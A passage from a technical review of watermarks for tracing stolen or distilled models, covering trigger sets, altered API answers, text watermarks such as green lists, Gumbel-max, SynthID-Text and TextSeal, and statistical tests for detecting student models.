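Jia and colleagues tried to make the network use the same units for ordinary inputs and watermark triggers. Their triggers are pictures of one class with a small pattern added, such as a handwritten 1 with a white square, which the model learns to classify as a 9. The owner trains the network to represent these triggers and real 9s similarly in each layer. A thief who copies how the model recognises ordinary 9s should then also copy some of its response to the triggers.

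To measure how mixed the two groups are, the owner looks at each image's neighbours within a layer. A neighbour at distance d gets the weight e^(−d²/T), so close neighbours count most, and T sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The owner calculates what share of the total weight belongs to the image's own group, takes the negative logarithm and averages over all the images. This score, called the soft nearest neighbour loss, is low when triggers and real 9s form separate clusters and high when they overlap. Training then minimises

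total loss = ordinary loss − κ × (sum of the scores over the layers)

where κ sets how strongly to favour mixing. The owner alternates between batches of ordinary images, with κ set to zero, and batches that contain the triggers. This takes 1.5 to 2 times as much training data as usual.

The researchers assumed a strong thief who knew the model's design and had its original training images, but had to get the labels from the model. The table gives the test accuracy of the owner's models and the share of triggers that worked on stolen copies, minus the share that worked on unmarked models.

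| Task | Accuracy with ordinary triggers | Accuracy with entangled triggers | Ordinary triggers working after extraction | Entangled triggers working after extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 90.5% | 90.3% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 91.6% | 88.3% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken words | 98.1% | 97.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.4% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
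| CIFAR-100 | 54.1% | 53.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The watermark lowered accuracy by an average of 0.81 percentage points, mostly because of the deeper clothing network. That network is a ResNet, whose shortcut connections carry inputs past some of the layers. Jia and colleagues found it hard to mix its triggers with real images without causing errors. On CIFAR-10, the watermark was already weak before the theft, when only 26% of the triggers worked on the owner's model.

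According to the paper, fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence, even at the 18.7% rate on CIFAR-10. But 95% confidence is a low standard for an accusation, and the calculation treats every query as independent even though all the triggers share the same pattern and planted class. In the paper's tests, unmarked models often matched at rates below chance, which is reassuring, but an owner would need to check many independent models to put a reliable limit on false alarms.

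### Altered answers from the interface

A thief who never queries the model with the triggers can't copy them. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by making triggers out of the thief's own queries. The owner leaves the model unchanged and adds a program to its query interface that returns a wrong answer to a small share of queries. If a customer trains a copy on the answers, the copy learns these errors too. Sebastian Szyller and N. Asokan, who co-wrote *DAWN*, later co-wrote the critique of dataset inference.

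For each query, the program uses a secret key to compute a 256-bit number that depends on the input but looks random to anyone without the key. If the first half of the number falls below a threshold, the program alters the answer by shuffling the class probabilities in an order determined by the second half. The same input therefore always gets the same answer, whichever customer sends it. The owner records the altered answers given to each customer, so a positive result also identifies the customer whose queries trained the copy.

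A thief might send slightly different versions of an image and discard the image if the answers disagree. To prevent this, Szyller and colleagues propose calculating the number from a coarse summary of the image, taken from a middle layer of the model, so that near-identical images are treated the same way. In a test on handwritten digits, at least 85% of the altered queries kept consistent answers under small changes. In their other experiments, they calculated the number from the image itself.

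To test a suspect, the owner or a judge resends one customer's altered queries and counts how many of the wrong answers come back. With m classes and n altered queries, the probability that an independent model repeats at least k of them is

p = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) × (1/m)ʲ × (1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁻ʲ

The arithmetic is the same as for a trigger set. The chance of 1/m is probably too high for clear pictures, because a good independent model will give the right answer. It may be too low for ambiguous pictures, especially if the program swaps only the few most likely classes, since an independent model might choose the same runner-up.

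The owner may not know which customer to suspect. Szyller and colleagues therefore planned for a search through a million customers and required a p-value below 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶ for each, which keeps the chance of any false match below 2⁻⁶⁴. If the suspect model has to repeat more than half of the altered answers, reaching that p-value takes 109 altered answers for a model with ten classes and 27 for one with 256. The owner alters answers often enough that a thief will collect that many before having enough data for a useful copy. In six examples, this meant altering between 0.03% and 0.43% of answers.

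The watermark reduces accuracy by about this rate, for honest customers as well as thieves. At these rates, a customer gets one deliberate error in every 230 to 3,700 queries, which may be acceptable for a photo-sorting service but much less so for a medical one.

The researchers then ran two published extraction attacks on these six models. The stolen copies repeated between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers, so all six passed the test. For five of the six, the altered answers hardly changed the copy's accuracy. The sixth, a digit classifier, dropped from 95% to 79%.

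A thief can weaken the mark with training methods that discourage memorisation, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. In a harder test with 250 altered answers, a small CIFAR-10 model trained with dropout repeated only 25% of them at the point where it was most accurate. Its accuracy was then 77%, compared with 79% for ordinary training. The same 25% rate with the recommended 109 altered queries would give about 27 matches and a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. That is strong evidence against one customer the owner already suspected, but in a search through a million customers, about seven would match this well by chance. Szyller and colleagues point out that to choose the right settings and know when to stop training, a thief needs correctly labelled test data, which many thieves lack. Dropout also had little effect on the mark in larger CIFAR-10 networks.

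The owner can add this defence to a model already on sale, because it requires no retraining. But it marks only copies trained on the interface's answers. A thief who steals the weights gets an unmarked model, so an owner worried about both kinds of theft would also need a trigger set.

### Rehearsing the theft

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, simulate an extraction while planting the mark. The name is short for "Tuning to Survive". The owner starts with two models, one already trained on the triggers and one without them. The second plays the part of the thief's copy. The owner then repeats two steps:

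1. Update the copy so that its class probabilities on ordinary images move closer to those of the owner's model.
2. Measure the copy's loss on the triggers, then adjust the owner's model so that the update in step 1 would have made this loss lower.

The second step works because the copy's new weights depend on the answers of the owner's model. The owner can therefore calculate how a small change in the original would have changed the copy, and from that how it would have changed the copy's response to the triggers. In symbols, if θ_T are the weights of the owner's model and θ_S those of the copy after its update, the owner changes θ_T to reduce

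trigger loss(θ_S(θ_T)) + α × ordinary loss(θ_T)

A larger α preserves accuracy but weakens the mark. After many repetitions, the model's answers to ordinary images carry information that makes a copy respond to the triggers, even though the copy never trains on the triggers. The rehearsal needs only a few passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, each pass took about seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

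The default triggers for CIFAR-10 were 500 images with a computed pattern that resembles the model's representation of a truck, all labelled "frog". The mark lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.3% to 70.0% on CIFAR-100. Mei and colleagues also retested one of Jialong Zhang and colleagues' trigger designs and the entangled watermark for comparison. The table gives the average share of triggers that worked on stolen copies.

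| Extraction attack | 2018 triggers | Entangled watermark | T2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 queries, class probabilities | 1.2% | 15.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 queries, top class only | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 million synthetic queries | 84.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, 50,000 queries, class probabilities | 34.7% | 50.8% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50,000 queries, top class only | 0% | 3.6% | 68.7% |
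| CIFAR-100, 20 million synthetic queries | 72.0% | 75.4% | 100% |

The entangled watermark almost disappeared when the thief recorded only the top class, which is all that many public interfaces return. Mei and colleagues had an interest in showing that their method was better, but their CIFAR-10 figure of 15% for thefts that use class probabilities is close to the 18.7% that Jia and colleagues reported themselves. The synthetic queries fit the explanation for why marks vanish. Because a program generates them, they need not look like natural photographs, and some may be close enough to the triggers for the stolen model to pick up the mark.

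Most of the effect comes from the rehearsal. When the researchers left it out, the same truck-and-frog triggers worked on only 3.7% of attempts. The mark also survived in copies with a different design from the owner's model. In a small vision transformer, a very different type of network, 81% of the triggers worked. A thief with some correctly labelled data can weaken the mark more. When the researchers trained a smaller network on both the model's answers and the true labels of CIFAR-10, an average of 74% of the triggers worked, and the results varied widely between runs.

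T2S makes detection much easier but doesn't supply a p-value. All 500 triggers share a pattern and a planted class, so the binomial formula would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Unmarked CIFAR-10 models gave the planted answer only 0.3% of the time, on average over five runs. That's encouraging, but five models with no false alarm are still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level. For stronger evidence, an owner could test many more independent models, or plant several unrelated patterns and draw a class at random for each. With ten classes, an independent model would match eight such patterns with a probability of 10⁻⁸. Mei and colleagues tested only triggers with a single planted class, so it's not known whether the rehearsal can protect that many separate marks at once.

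### Secret prompts and responses in language models

The owner of a language model can use secret prompts as triggers. The owner writes prompts that no ordinary user would type, chooses a response for each, and fine-tunes the model on these pairs along with ordinary text. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the prompts and needs only its text answers.

Language models have many more possible answers than classifiers, so a few pairs can be enough. Suppose an owner plants ten pairs and draws each response at random from a list of 1,000 words. An independent model gives a given planted word with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and the probability that it matches three or more is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. That is roughly as convincing as 29 or 30 matches out of 100 with a ten-class classifier. Drawing the responses at random is just as important here. If the owner picks a response that fits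 the prompt naturally, other models may give it too, and if all ten prompts have the same response, the matches are no longer independent.

An owner with more pairs can use the mark in more disputes. If the owner has ten pairs and reveals three in each dispute, they can go to court three times, provided that all the pairs still work. An owner may also want to put different pairs in each customer's copy to find out who leaked the model. Uchida and colleagues had already suggested individual marks for this purpose. But the model must memorise every additional pair, which may affect its answers to similar prompts. The small accuracy losses in image classifiers don't show how many pairs a language model can hold.

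A copy of the weights contains all the pairs. Fine-tuning on ordinary text may erase some of them, even though it doesn't train against them directly. In their survey of identity technologies, Liu and colleagues write that an identifying mark should also withstand quantisation (storing the weights with less precision), merging with another model and deliberate suppression of the triggers. Before releasing a model, an owner can make several altered copies and count how many pairs still work in each. The lowest count is a rough estimate of how many matches to expect from a stolen model.

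Similar pairs can protect a dataset. Liu and colleagues describe schemes that hide invisible characters, or a cue followed by a reply, in documents before publication, then prompt a suspect model with the cue. If the output matches what was hidden, that supports the claim that the model trained on those documents. A match on pairs planted only in the owner's model instead suggests that the suspect model was derived from that model's weights.

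Distillation causes the same problem that extraction causes for classifiers. A student trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts never sees the secret pairs, so it is unlikely to learn them. An owner who wants to trace students therefore needs a mark in the ordinary answers, such as a statistical bias in word choice.

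## Watermarked text as a tracer of distillation

An owner can mark a teacher model's ordinary answers by hiding a text watermark in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, and normally a random number decides between them. A watermarking program instead computes that number from a secret key and the last few tokens (the window). Readers can't tell the difference, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text follows them more closely than expected by chance.

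### Green lists

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the first such schemes for modern language models in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). The key and the window seed a random number generator, which marks a fraction γ of the vocabulary as "green". The program then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before converting scores into probabilities. This multiplies the odds of picking a green token by e^δ. Each window has its own green list, so "grey" may be green after "cold and" but not after "dark and".

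With γ = 0.25 and δ = 3, the program picks a green token about 87% of the time, instead of 25%, when many tokens are equally likely. But if the model gives a single non-green token a probability of 99.9%, the program still picks that token about 98% of the time. The watermark is therefore strong in free prose and weak wherever only one word is right, as in arithmetic and much computer code.

To look for the mark, the owner rebuilds the green list at every position, counts the green tokens among the T tokens of the text, and applies a formula given in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023):

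z = (greens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

An unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds γT. If γ = 0.5 and 150 of 200 tokens are green, z is 7.1 and the p-value is roughly 10⁻¹². The owner needs the key for this calculation, but not the language model.

Favoring green tokens can make answers worse. When Ma and colleagues applied a green-list watermark to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 89% to 71%.

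### Marks that leave the average unchanged

The Gumbel-max scheme, which goes back to a proposal by Scott Aaronson in 2022, avoids this bias. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe how it works. The key and the window give each candidate token v a number R_v between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token a probability of p_v, the program picks the token with the largest value of

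R_v^(1/p_v)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" has 40%, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The values are then 0.31 and 0.41, so the program writes "grey". Across all possible keys, it would write "grey" exactly 40% of the time.

The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) for the tokens in a text. The average is 1 per token in unmarked text. In marked text, it is 1.5 when the program chose between two equally likely tokens and 1 when only one token was possible.

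With Gumbel-max, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer, which is a drawback in practice. The model can also get stuck in a loop, because a repeated window produces the same numbers. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids this with a tournament. The key and the window determine each token's score in each of several rounds, and tokens with better scores are more likely, but not certain, to win. According to Nature Asia, one mode strengthens the watermark but slightly reduces quality, and another preserves quality. The developers compared about 20 million answers from Google's Gemini and found no loss of quality in the second mode.

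TextSeal, developed at Meta, keeps the Gumbel-max rule but switches at random between two keys, using the first for 90% of tokens by default. Its detector gives more weight to positions where several tokens were plausible. When human raters compared 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers, 79% of the comparisons were ties and the rest split almost evenly.

These schemes leave the probabilities unchanged only on average over all possible keys. An owner uses one or two keys, so the watermark favors the same tokens whenever a given window appears, and a student model can learn that bias.

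### How a student inherits the mark

Training raises the probability of each token in the training text, given the tokens before it. If the teacher's key puts "grey" on the green list after "cold and", the word appears there more often in the student's training data than in ordinary English, and the student learns to produce it more often there. The student doesn't learn a general preference for green words, because no word is green after every window of preceding tokens. The green list for one window also gives no information about the list for another, so the student learns the watermark only for windows that occurred in its training data, and mostly for those that occurred often.

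Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues showed in 2020 that specially altered images leave a detectable trace in classifiers trained on them, an effect they called radioactivity. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found the same effect with watermarked text.

The inherited mark is usually much too weak to detect in a single answer. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the student picks green words 50.5% of the time. In 1,000 words (counting each as one token), the owner would expect 505 green ones, so z is 5/√250, or about 0.3. An unmarked model would score at least that high 38% of the time. In a million words, the owner would expect 505,000 green ones, so z is 5,000/500, or 10, and the p-value is about 10⁻²³. Because z grows with the square root of the number of words, the owner would need a hundred times as much text to reach the same z if the student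 had a tenth of this bias.

Window length strongly affects how well a watermark can trace students. Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on text marked with a green list and scored 30,000 tokens of each student's output. The p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one-token windows, 10⁻¹⁰ with two-token windows and only 0.04 with four-token windows. There are so many possible longer windows that few recur in the training data. The teacher's own text was about equally easy to recognise in all three cases, so a watermark that identifies AI text well can still be poor at tracing students.

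### Counting repeated contexts once

The formula for z treats every token as an independent coin toss. But if the same token follows the same window 10,000 times, it is green either every time or never. Suppose an innocent model writes a million tokens and repeats one stock phrase so often that the same token follows the same window 10,000 times. If that token is green, it adds 10,000 green tokens where the formula expects 5,000. The green total is then about 505,000 and z is 10, the same as for the student in the example. To prevent this, the tester scores each combination of window and token only once.

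Scoring each combination only once isn't enough if the tester prompts the suspect model with marked text. Models often copy phrases from their prompts, and the copied phrases contain the teacher's green tokens. Sander and colleagues tested models that had not trained on any marked text. Even with each combination scored once, the average p-value from the models' text answers was below 10⁻³⁰, which would wrongly be taken as very strong evidence that they had. They then also skipped any window that had already appeared in the prompt or, when the model was reading a supplied text, earlier in that text. The average p-values rose to between 0.42 and 0.46, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give.

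With these precautions, the p-value depends only on the random draw of the key, so the owner doesn't need a held-out set.

### Testing with and without the training text

For their main experiment, Sander and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark used a green list with γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and two-token windows. They then fine-tuned the older Llama 1, which, like the Llama 2 model, had 7 billion weights, on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. The share of marked text made little difference to Llama 1's average score on four of the benchmarks, which was 15.8% with no marked text and 15.7% with only marked text.

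If the student's weights are open or its next-token probabilities are visible, the tester can use what the paper calls "reading mode", feeding the teacher's marked text to the student and checking, at each position, whether the student's most likely next token is green. This recreates the contexts in which the student could have learned the mark. With only black-box access, the tester sends prompts, collects the answers and scores only windows that are common in the teacher's marked text.

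The result also depends on whether the owner kept the answers the student trained on. Without them, the tester has to use newly generated text from the same teacher. The table gives p-values for different shares of marked text in the student's training data.

| Marked text available to the tester | Reading mode | Black-box test |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training text | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked |
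| New text from the same teacher | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked, below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked |

Reading mode used 225,000 scored predictions. For the black-box test, the researchers generated about 1.5 million tokens and kept 600,000 after filtering, which they estimated at around 10,000 queries. Membership inference without a watermark also reached a p-value of 10⁻³⁰, but only when the tester had both the training text and the student's probabilities.

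An owner may have a large log of answers without knowing which ones the thief used. With 5% of the training data marked, reading mode gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶ when one in 1,000 of the logged answers had gone into training. The p-value fell to 10⁻¹⁶ when the share was one in 20, and below 10⁻³⁰ when it was one in ten. An owner who can narrow the log to a few suspicious accounts therefore has a much stronger test.

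The tester also has to choose text similar to what the thief collected. When the researchers trained a student on marked English text and prompted it in other languages, the weakest result was a p-value of 0.008. An owner who doesn't know what the thief collected can test several languages or subjects and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which accounts for the number of tests. In this experiment, the combined p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰.

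The watermark is also easier to detect when the student trains harder on the text. For students trained only on watermarked text, 10,000 predictions gave a p-value of about 10⁻³² at the standard learning rate and 10⁻⁵⁸ at ten times that rate. With QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, the p-value was 10⁻¹¹.

These results are strong for the case where a developer fine-tunes on a collection taken largely from one teacher, but less informative where a developer mixes a little of the teacher's text into a much larger training run. The smallest share of marked text in the experiments was 1%, and detecting that little required access to the training text.

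### An experiment on reasoning traces

Many distillers want reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. Mathematical reasoning allows less choice of words than ordinary prose, so it is a harder test for a watermark.

Sander, Chang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve 5,000 mathematics problems with each of three watermarks and once without any. Each watermark used a three-token window. The researchers discarded wrong, unfinished and repetitive solutions, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student, on each remaining set. To test each student, they fed it the solutions it had been trained on in reading mode and scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million distinct predictions.

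| Watermark on the teacher's traces | Traces used for training | Student's accuracy on GSM8K | Student's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | Not reported |

The student solved 64.5% of the problems before fine-tuning, so the marked traces were still useful training data. All three marks were easy to detect after fine-tuning. TextSeal's lead over Gumbel-max came partly from having more usable traces, because Gumbel-max caused more repetitive loops. When the researchers gave each student the same amount of data, Gumbel-max left the strongest signal.

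The paper also reports a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal in what appears to be the same test, without explaining the difference. Either figure would be overwhelming evidence. It matters more that the paper gives no result for the unmarked student, which would have shown whether the test wrongly flags a model trained on the same problems without a watermark. The researchers did follow the 2024 rules for repeated contexts, which makes a false positive less likely.

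The experiment's conditions also favoured the owner, because every training trace carried the mark and the tester had all of them. *Watermark Basins* (2026), which develops a black-box alternative, calls this kind of test "idealized" because it tests the student on the same traces the thief used for distillation.

### Marks in meaning and behaviour

A thief can weaken a watermark that depends on exact words by paraphrasing the teacher model's answers before training on them. Some researchers therefore put the watermark in what the teacher writes about or how it behaves.

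Ma and colleagues have a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning traces and insert a short statement, such as "x137 = 666", into 10% of them. The owner later prompts a suspect model with "x137 =" and checks whether it continues with "666". This is similar to planting a secret prompt and response in the teacher, except that the pair appears in the teacher's ordinary answers, where a student model can learn it.

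The test needs few queries. With five, it detected the mark in every trial on a student with 8 billion weights, in 98% of trials on one with 1.5 billion, and in 55% on one with 3 billion. With 20, it detected the mark in each of the three students in at least 99% of trials. It gave no false alarms with five queries, but with 20 it wrongly flagged one of the three unmarked models in 2% of trials.

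Those false-alarm rates come from repeated trials on the same few models, so they don't measure how often other independent models would give the planted answer. 666 is a famous number that a model might produce for other reasons, so a randomly drawn six-digit number would be better evidence. Ma and colleagues also tried "Are you distilled from watermarked outputs? Answer = Yes", which would be poor evidence because a model that wasn't trained on watermarked outputs could easily answer yes.

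In the same comparison, even 20 queries did not reveal a green-list watermark in either Llama student. But 20 answers to school mathematics problems contain far too little text to reveal a slight bias in word choice, so the students may still have learned it. The comparison does show that the planted statement can be detected with fewer queries, although anyone who reads the trace can see it.

In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) used a hidden instruction to make the teacher end its answers with a question about the user's situation or aims. This habit served as the mark. They trained 63 students with about a billion weights each, with three runs for every combination of three model families and seven versions of the training data. Another language model then judged whether the students' answers to 561 new prompts contained the mark. The table shows how often the teacher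 and the students asked such questions.

| Instruction to the teacher | Teacher | Gemma students | OLMo students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask after every answer | 91% | 81% | 74% | 41% |
| Ask after about a fifth of answers | 18% | 16% | 32% | 16% |
| No instruction | 0.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

With the strongest version, the students' rates were 89%, 81% and 45% of the teacher's. The researchers could not explain why the OLMo students asked more often than their teacher in the weaker version. A subtler habit also transferred. The teacher included phrases such as "If you're aiming for…" in about a fifth of its answers, and between 7% and 12% of the students' answers then contained one, compared with under 2% without the mark. A small group of twenty volunteers rated conversations with and without the marks about equally.

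This shows that students pick up habits, but it doesn't yet give an owner strong evidence of theft. Yang and colleagues started all the students from base models because these had not been trained to act as assistants and so hardly ever asked follow-up questions. A competitor's finished assistant might ask such questions because its own developer wanted it to, and the experiments did not measure how often that happens. There is also no secret key from which to calculate a p-value. An owner could randomly choose the subjects on which the teacher asks questions, then check whether the suspect asks more often on those subjects than on others. It is unknown whether students would learn this pattern.

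A behavioural mark can even transfer to a student that never receives the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them numerically. The student still learned preferences for certain answer forms and solution strategies, and these preferences matched the secret code behind the mark. A watermark in the teacher's word choice would be useless in this setting.

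### Text watermarks in use

Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 watermark the text they generate, using a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, after it and several other major developers signed a code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies worldwide, including to text that customers obtain through the API or cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Someone collecting training data would probably use these channels.

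Anthropic has since added the watermark to several older models. On one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the settings that control the randomness of the model's word choice.

Google announced SynthID for text in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) and uses it in Gemini. It also released the method for other developers. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes the main goal as helping developers tell whether a text came from their own model.

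Neither of Anthropic's two explanations mentions distillation, but the Meta researchers behind TextSeal list detecting unauthorised distillation among its uses. In its review of existing defences against distillation, *Watermark Basins* says that Anthropic and Google monitor for suspicious queries.

The SynthID-Text result on reasoning traces suggests that the deployed marks could also trace student models, but this depends on details the companies may not disclose. Anthropic describes the window only as "a few words", and in the 2024 experiments, windows of two and four tokens gave very different results. A company that often changed its key would also leave a weaker trace, because the student's training text would not repeat the same preferences.

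Even a clear trace would not show how the student's developer got the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press releases written by people could carry the mark if the writers had used Claude to edit or translate them, so a developer might collect marked text from public websites. Anthropic's watermark also contains no information about the customer. To link a student to an account, the company would need records of who sent which queries.

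## Testing a suspected student through its answers alone

An owner who suspects a competitor can usually only send questions to the competitor's model and read the answers, and seldom knows which of the teacher's answers the competitor trained on. The black-box test that Sander and colleagues published in 2024 works under these limits. It counts the words that the key favours, but it loses power quickly as the window grows. It also does badly if the competitor collected the teacher's answers at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable words more often, so the key can influence fewer choices.

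*Watermark Basins*, published by researchers at Meta in October 2026, describes a stronger procedure than counting words, called Watermark Basin Alignment. The owner works out how a small model would change if it trained on the suspect's answers, then checks whether training on the teacher's marked answers would change it in a similar way.

### Turning answers into a p-value

The owner first chooses a domain, such as mathematics, in which the competitor's model seems to rival their own. They draw all the questions from this domain and keep two separate pools, one for preparing the test and one for testing the suspect model.

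The owner's model then answers 512 of the preparation questions using the real key, and again using each of 999 decoy keys. The owner draws the decoys the same way as the real key but never uses them in production. The suspect answers 1,900 questions from the other pool, and the owner keeps the first 512 tokens of each of these answers, about a million tokens in all.

To compare these texts, the owner uses a probe, which is a small model whose weights stay fixed during the test. In the main experiments, the probe was a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and a small set of added weights, which the researchers had briefly trained on about 450 unmarked answers from the teacher. For each question x and answer y, the owner computes

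g(x, y) = ∇ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the probe gives to the answer, and ∇ is the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each of the added weights slightly to make the answer more probable. The owner never makes these changes and uses the gradient only to describe the answer by what a model would learn from it.

The test averages the gradients of the suspect's answers into one vector, and averages the gradients of the teacher's answers into one vector for each of the 1,000 keys. A fixed random projection shortens every vector to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between them. If the suspect learned the real key's word preferences, its vector should point partly in the same direction as that key's vector.

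Every key seems to match at first, because all the answers would teach the probe to write mathematics. The researchers therefore collected answers from 43 ordinary models that had never trained on marked text and found the 100 directions in which these models' gradients varied most. They removed those directions from every list and compared what remained using the cosine, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

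Suppose each list had only three numbers, and the first one reflected mathematics in general. The suspect's list is (10, 1, 0), the real key's is (10, 0.8, 0.2) and a decoy's is (10, −0.5, 0.9). The suspect's cosine is 0.9996 with the real key and 0.985 with the decoy, so both look like near-perfect matches. Without the first number, the cosines are 0.97 and −0.49, so only the real key matches.

Finally, the owner ranks the real key among the decoys by these scores. If M is the number of decoys, then

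p = (1 + number of decoys scoring at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1)

If the suspect never learned from text written with the real key, that key is one of 1,000 random draws and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If four decoys score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none do, it is 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 decoys. With 99 decoys, the smallest would be 0.01.

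The 1 in the numerator counts the real key. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why leaving it out is a mistake. Without it, the owner would report a p-value of zero whenever the real key ranked first, which happens with one innocent suspect in 1,000. A p-value of zero also remains significant after any correction for repeated testing. In the paper's example, researchers run 30,000 genetic tests with 1,000 random comparisons each, and about 30 of the tests give zero by chance.

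The same model produced all 1,000 sets of teacher answers from the same questions, so a suspect that merely writes like the teacher should resemble them all about equally. As a check, the Meta researchers trained 50 students on unmarked answers from the same teacher. The test flagged none of them, even at the 5% significance level.

Preparing the 1,000 sets took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor, and an owner has to repeat this for each new teacher or domain. Testing each suspect then takes about 1.6 hours of computing, plus the 1,900 queries.

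### Detection rates

The teacher in the main experiment was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the TextSeal watermark. For each window length, the researchers trained 1,200 students across 24 designs with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Each student learned from 1,900 correct, watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the share of students that the new test and the 2024 word-count test detected at two false-positive rates.

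| Window | New test, 1% | Word-count test, 1% | New test, 0.1% | Word-count test, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86% | 52% | 79% | 29% |
| Two tokens | 78% | 29% | 66% | 12% |
| Three tokens | 65% | 7% | 45% | 1.3% |

The new test is clearly better, but with three-token windows it still misses more than half of the students at the stricter level. The comparison also uses the plain version of the word-count test. In a smaller experiment with three-token windows, giving more weight to positions where the teacher had several plausible words raised that test's detection rate from 8% to 24% at a 1% false-positive rate, while the new test detected 98% of the same students.

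Longer windows probably weaken the new test, as they do the old one, because they recur less often. The suspect's answers can match the teacher's only if some windows in the thief's training data also occur in the preparation answers, though the new test seems to make much better use of those windows than the old one does.

The new test missed most of the students that had learned little mathematics. With one-token windows and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it detected 7% of the Gemma 2 students, which solved only 11% of the GSM8K school problems. The researchers conclude that a student can escape detection only by failing to learn what the thief wanted it to learn. Two of their results count against this. The word-count test detected 88% of the same Gemma 2 students, so they had learned the mark despite learning little mathematics. Students built on the Qwen3-8B base model and trained with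 three-token windows solved 87% of the problems, yet the new test detected only 24% of these students at the same false-positive rate.

The probe may explain some of the Gemma failures, since it was a Qwen model, which divides text into tokens differently than Gemma does. Detection of Qwen students fell from 89% to between 34% and 72% when the probes came from other model families. An owner can reduce the risk of missing a student by running both tests on the same answers and halving the significance level for each.

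The new test was also less sensitive to temperature than the word-count test. When the thief collected answers at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, the new test still detected all 100 students with one-token windows at a 1% false-positive rate, while the word-count test detected 7%. With three-token windows, the new test's detection rate fell from 99% to 51%.

The procedure needs only text written under each key, so it works with different watermarks. With three-token windows and a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 96% of students when the teacher used SynthID-Text and 68% when the teacher used a green list. The first result is encouraging for Google and Anthropic, which both use versions of SynthID-Text. OpenAI uses another scheme, textGrain, according to *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026). The distillation experiments did not include textGrain.

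Deployed watermarks may also be harder to trace than those in the distillation experiments. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) used four-token windows for SynthID-Text, longer than any window in those experiments. Commercial services also often use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. In the *TextSeal2* experiments, the detector recognised 89% of 200-token SynthID-Text answers without speculative decoding and 50% with it. A weaker watermark in the teacher's answers would probably leave less of a trace in a student trained on them.

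### Choosing the domain

In the main experiment, the suspected students answered under the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a question) that the thief had used to collect the teacher's solutions. An owner might not know that prompt. With the thief's prompt and three-token windows, the test detected 88% of students built on one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 45% under a neutral prompt.

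The choice of questions affects detection even more. The researchers tested 100 students trained on OpenR1-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, using questions from five sources and rebuilding the test for each source. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Source of the questions | One-token windows | Three-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, using new problems | 100% | 83% |
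| MATH, another mathematics collection | 74% | 38% |
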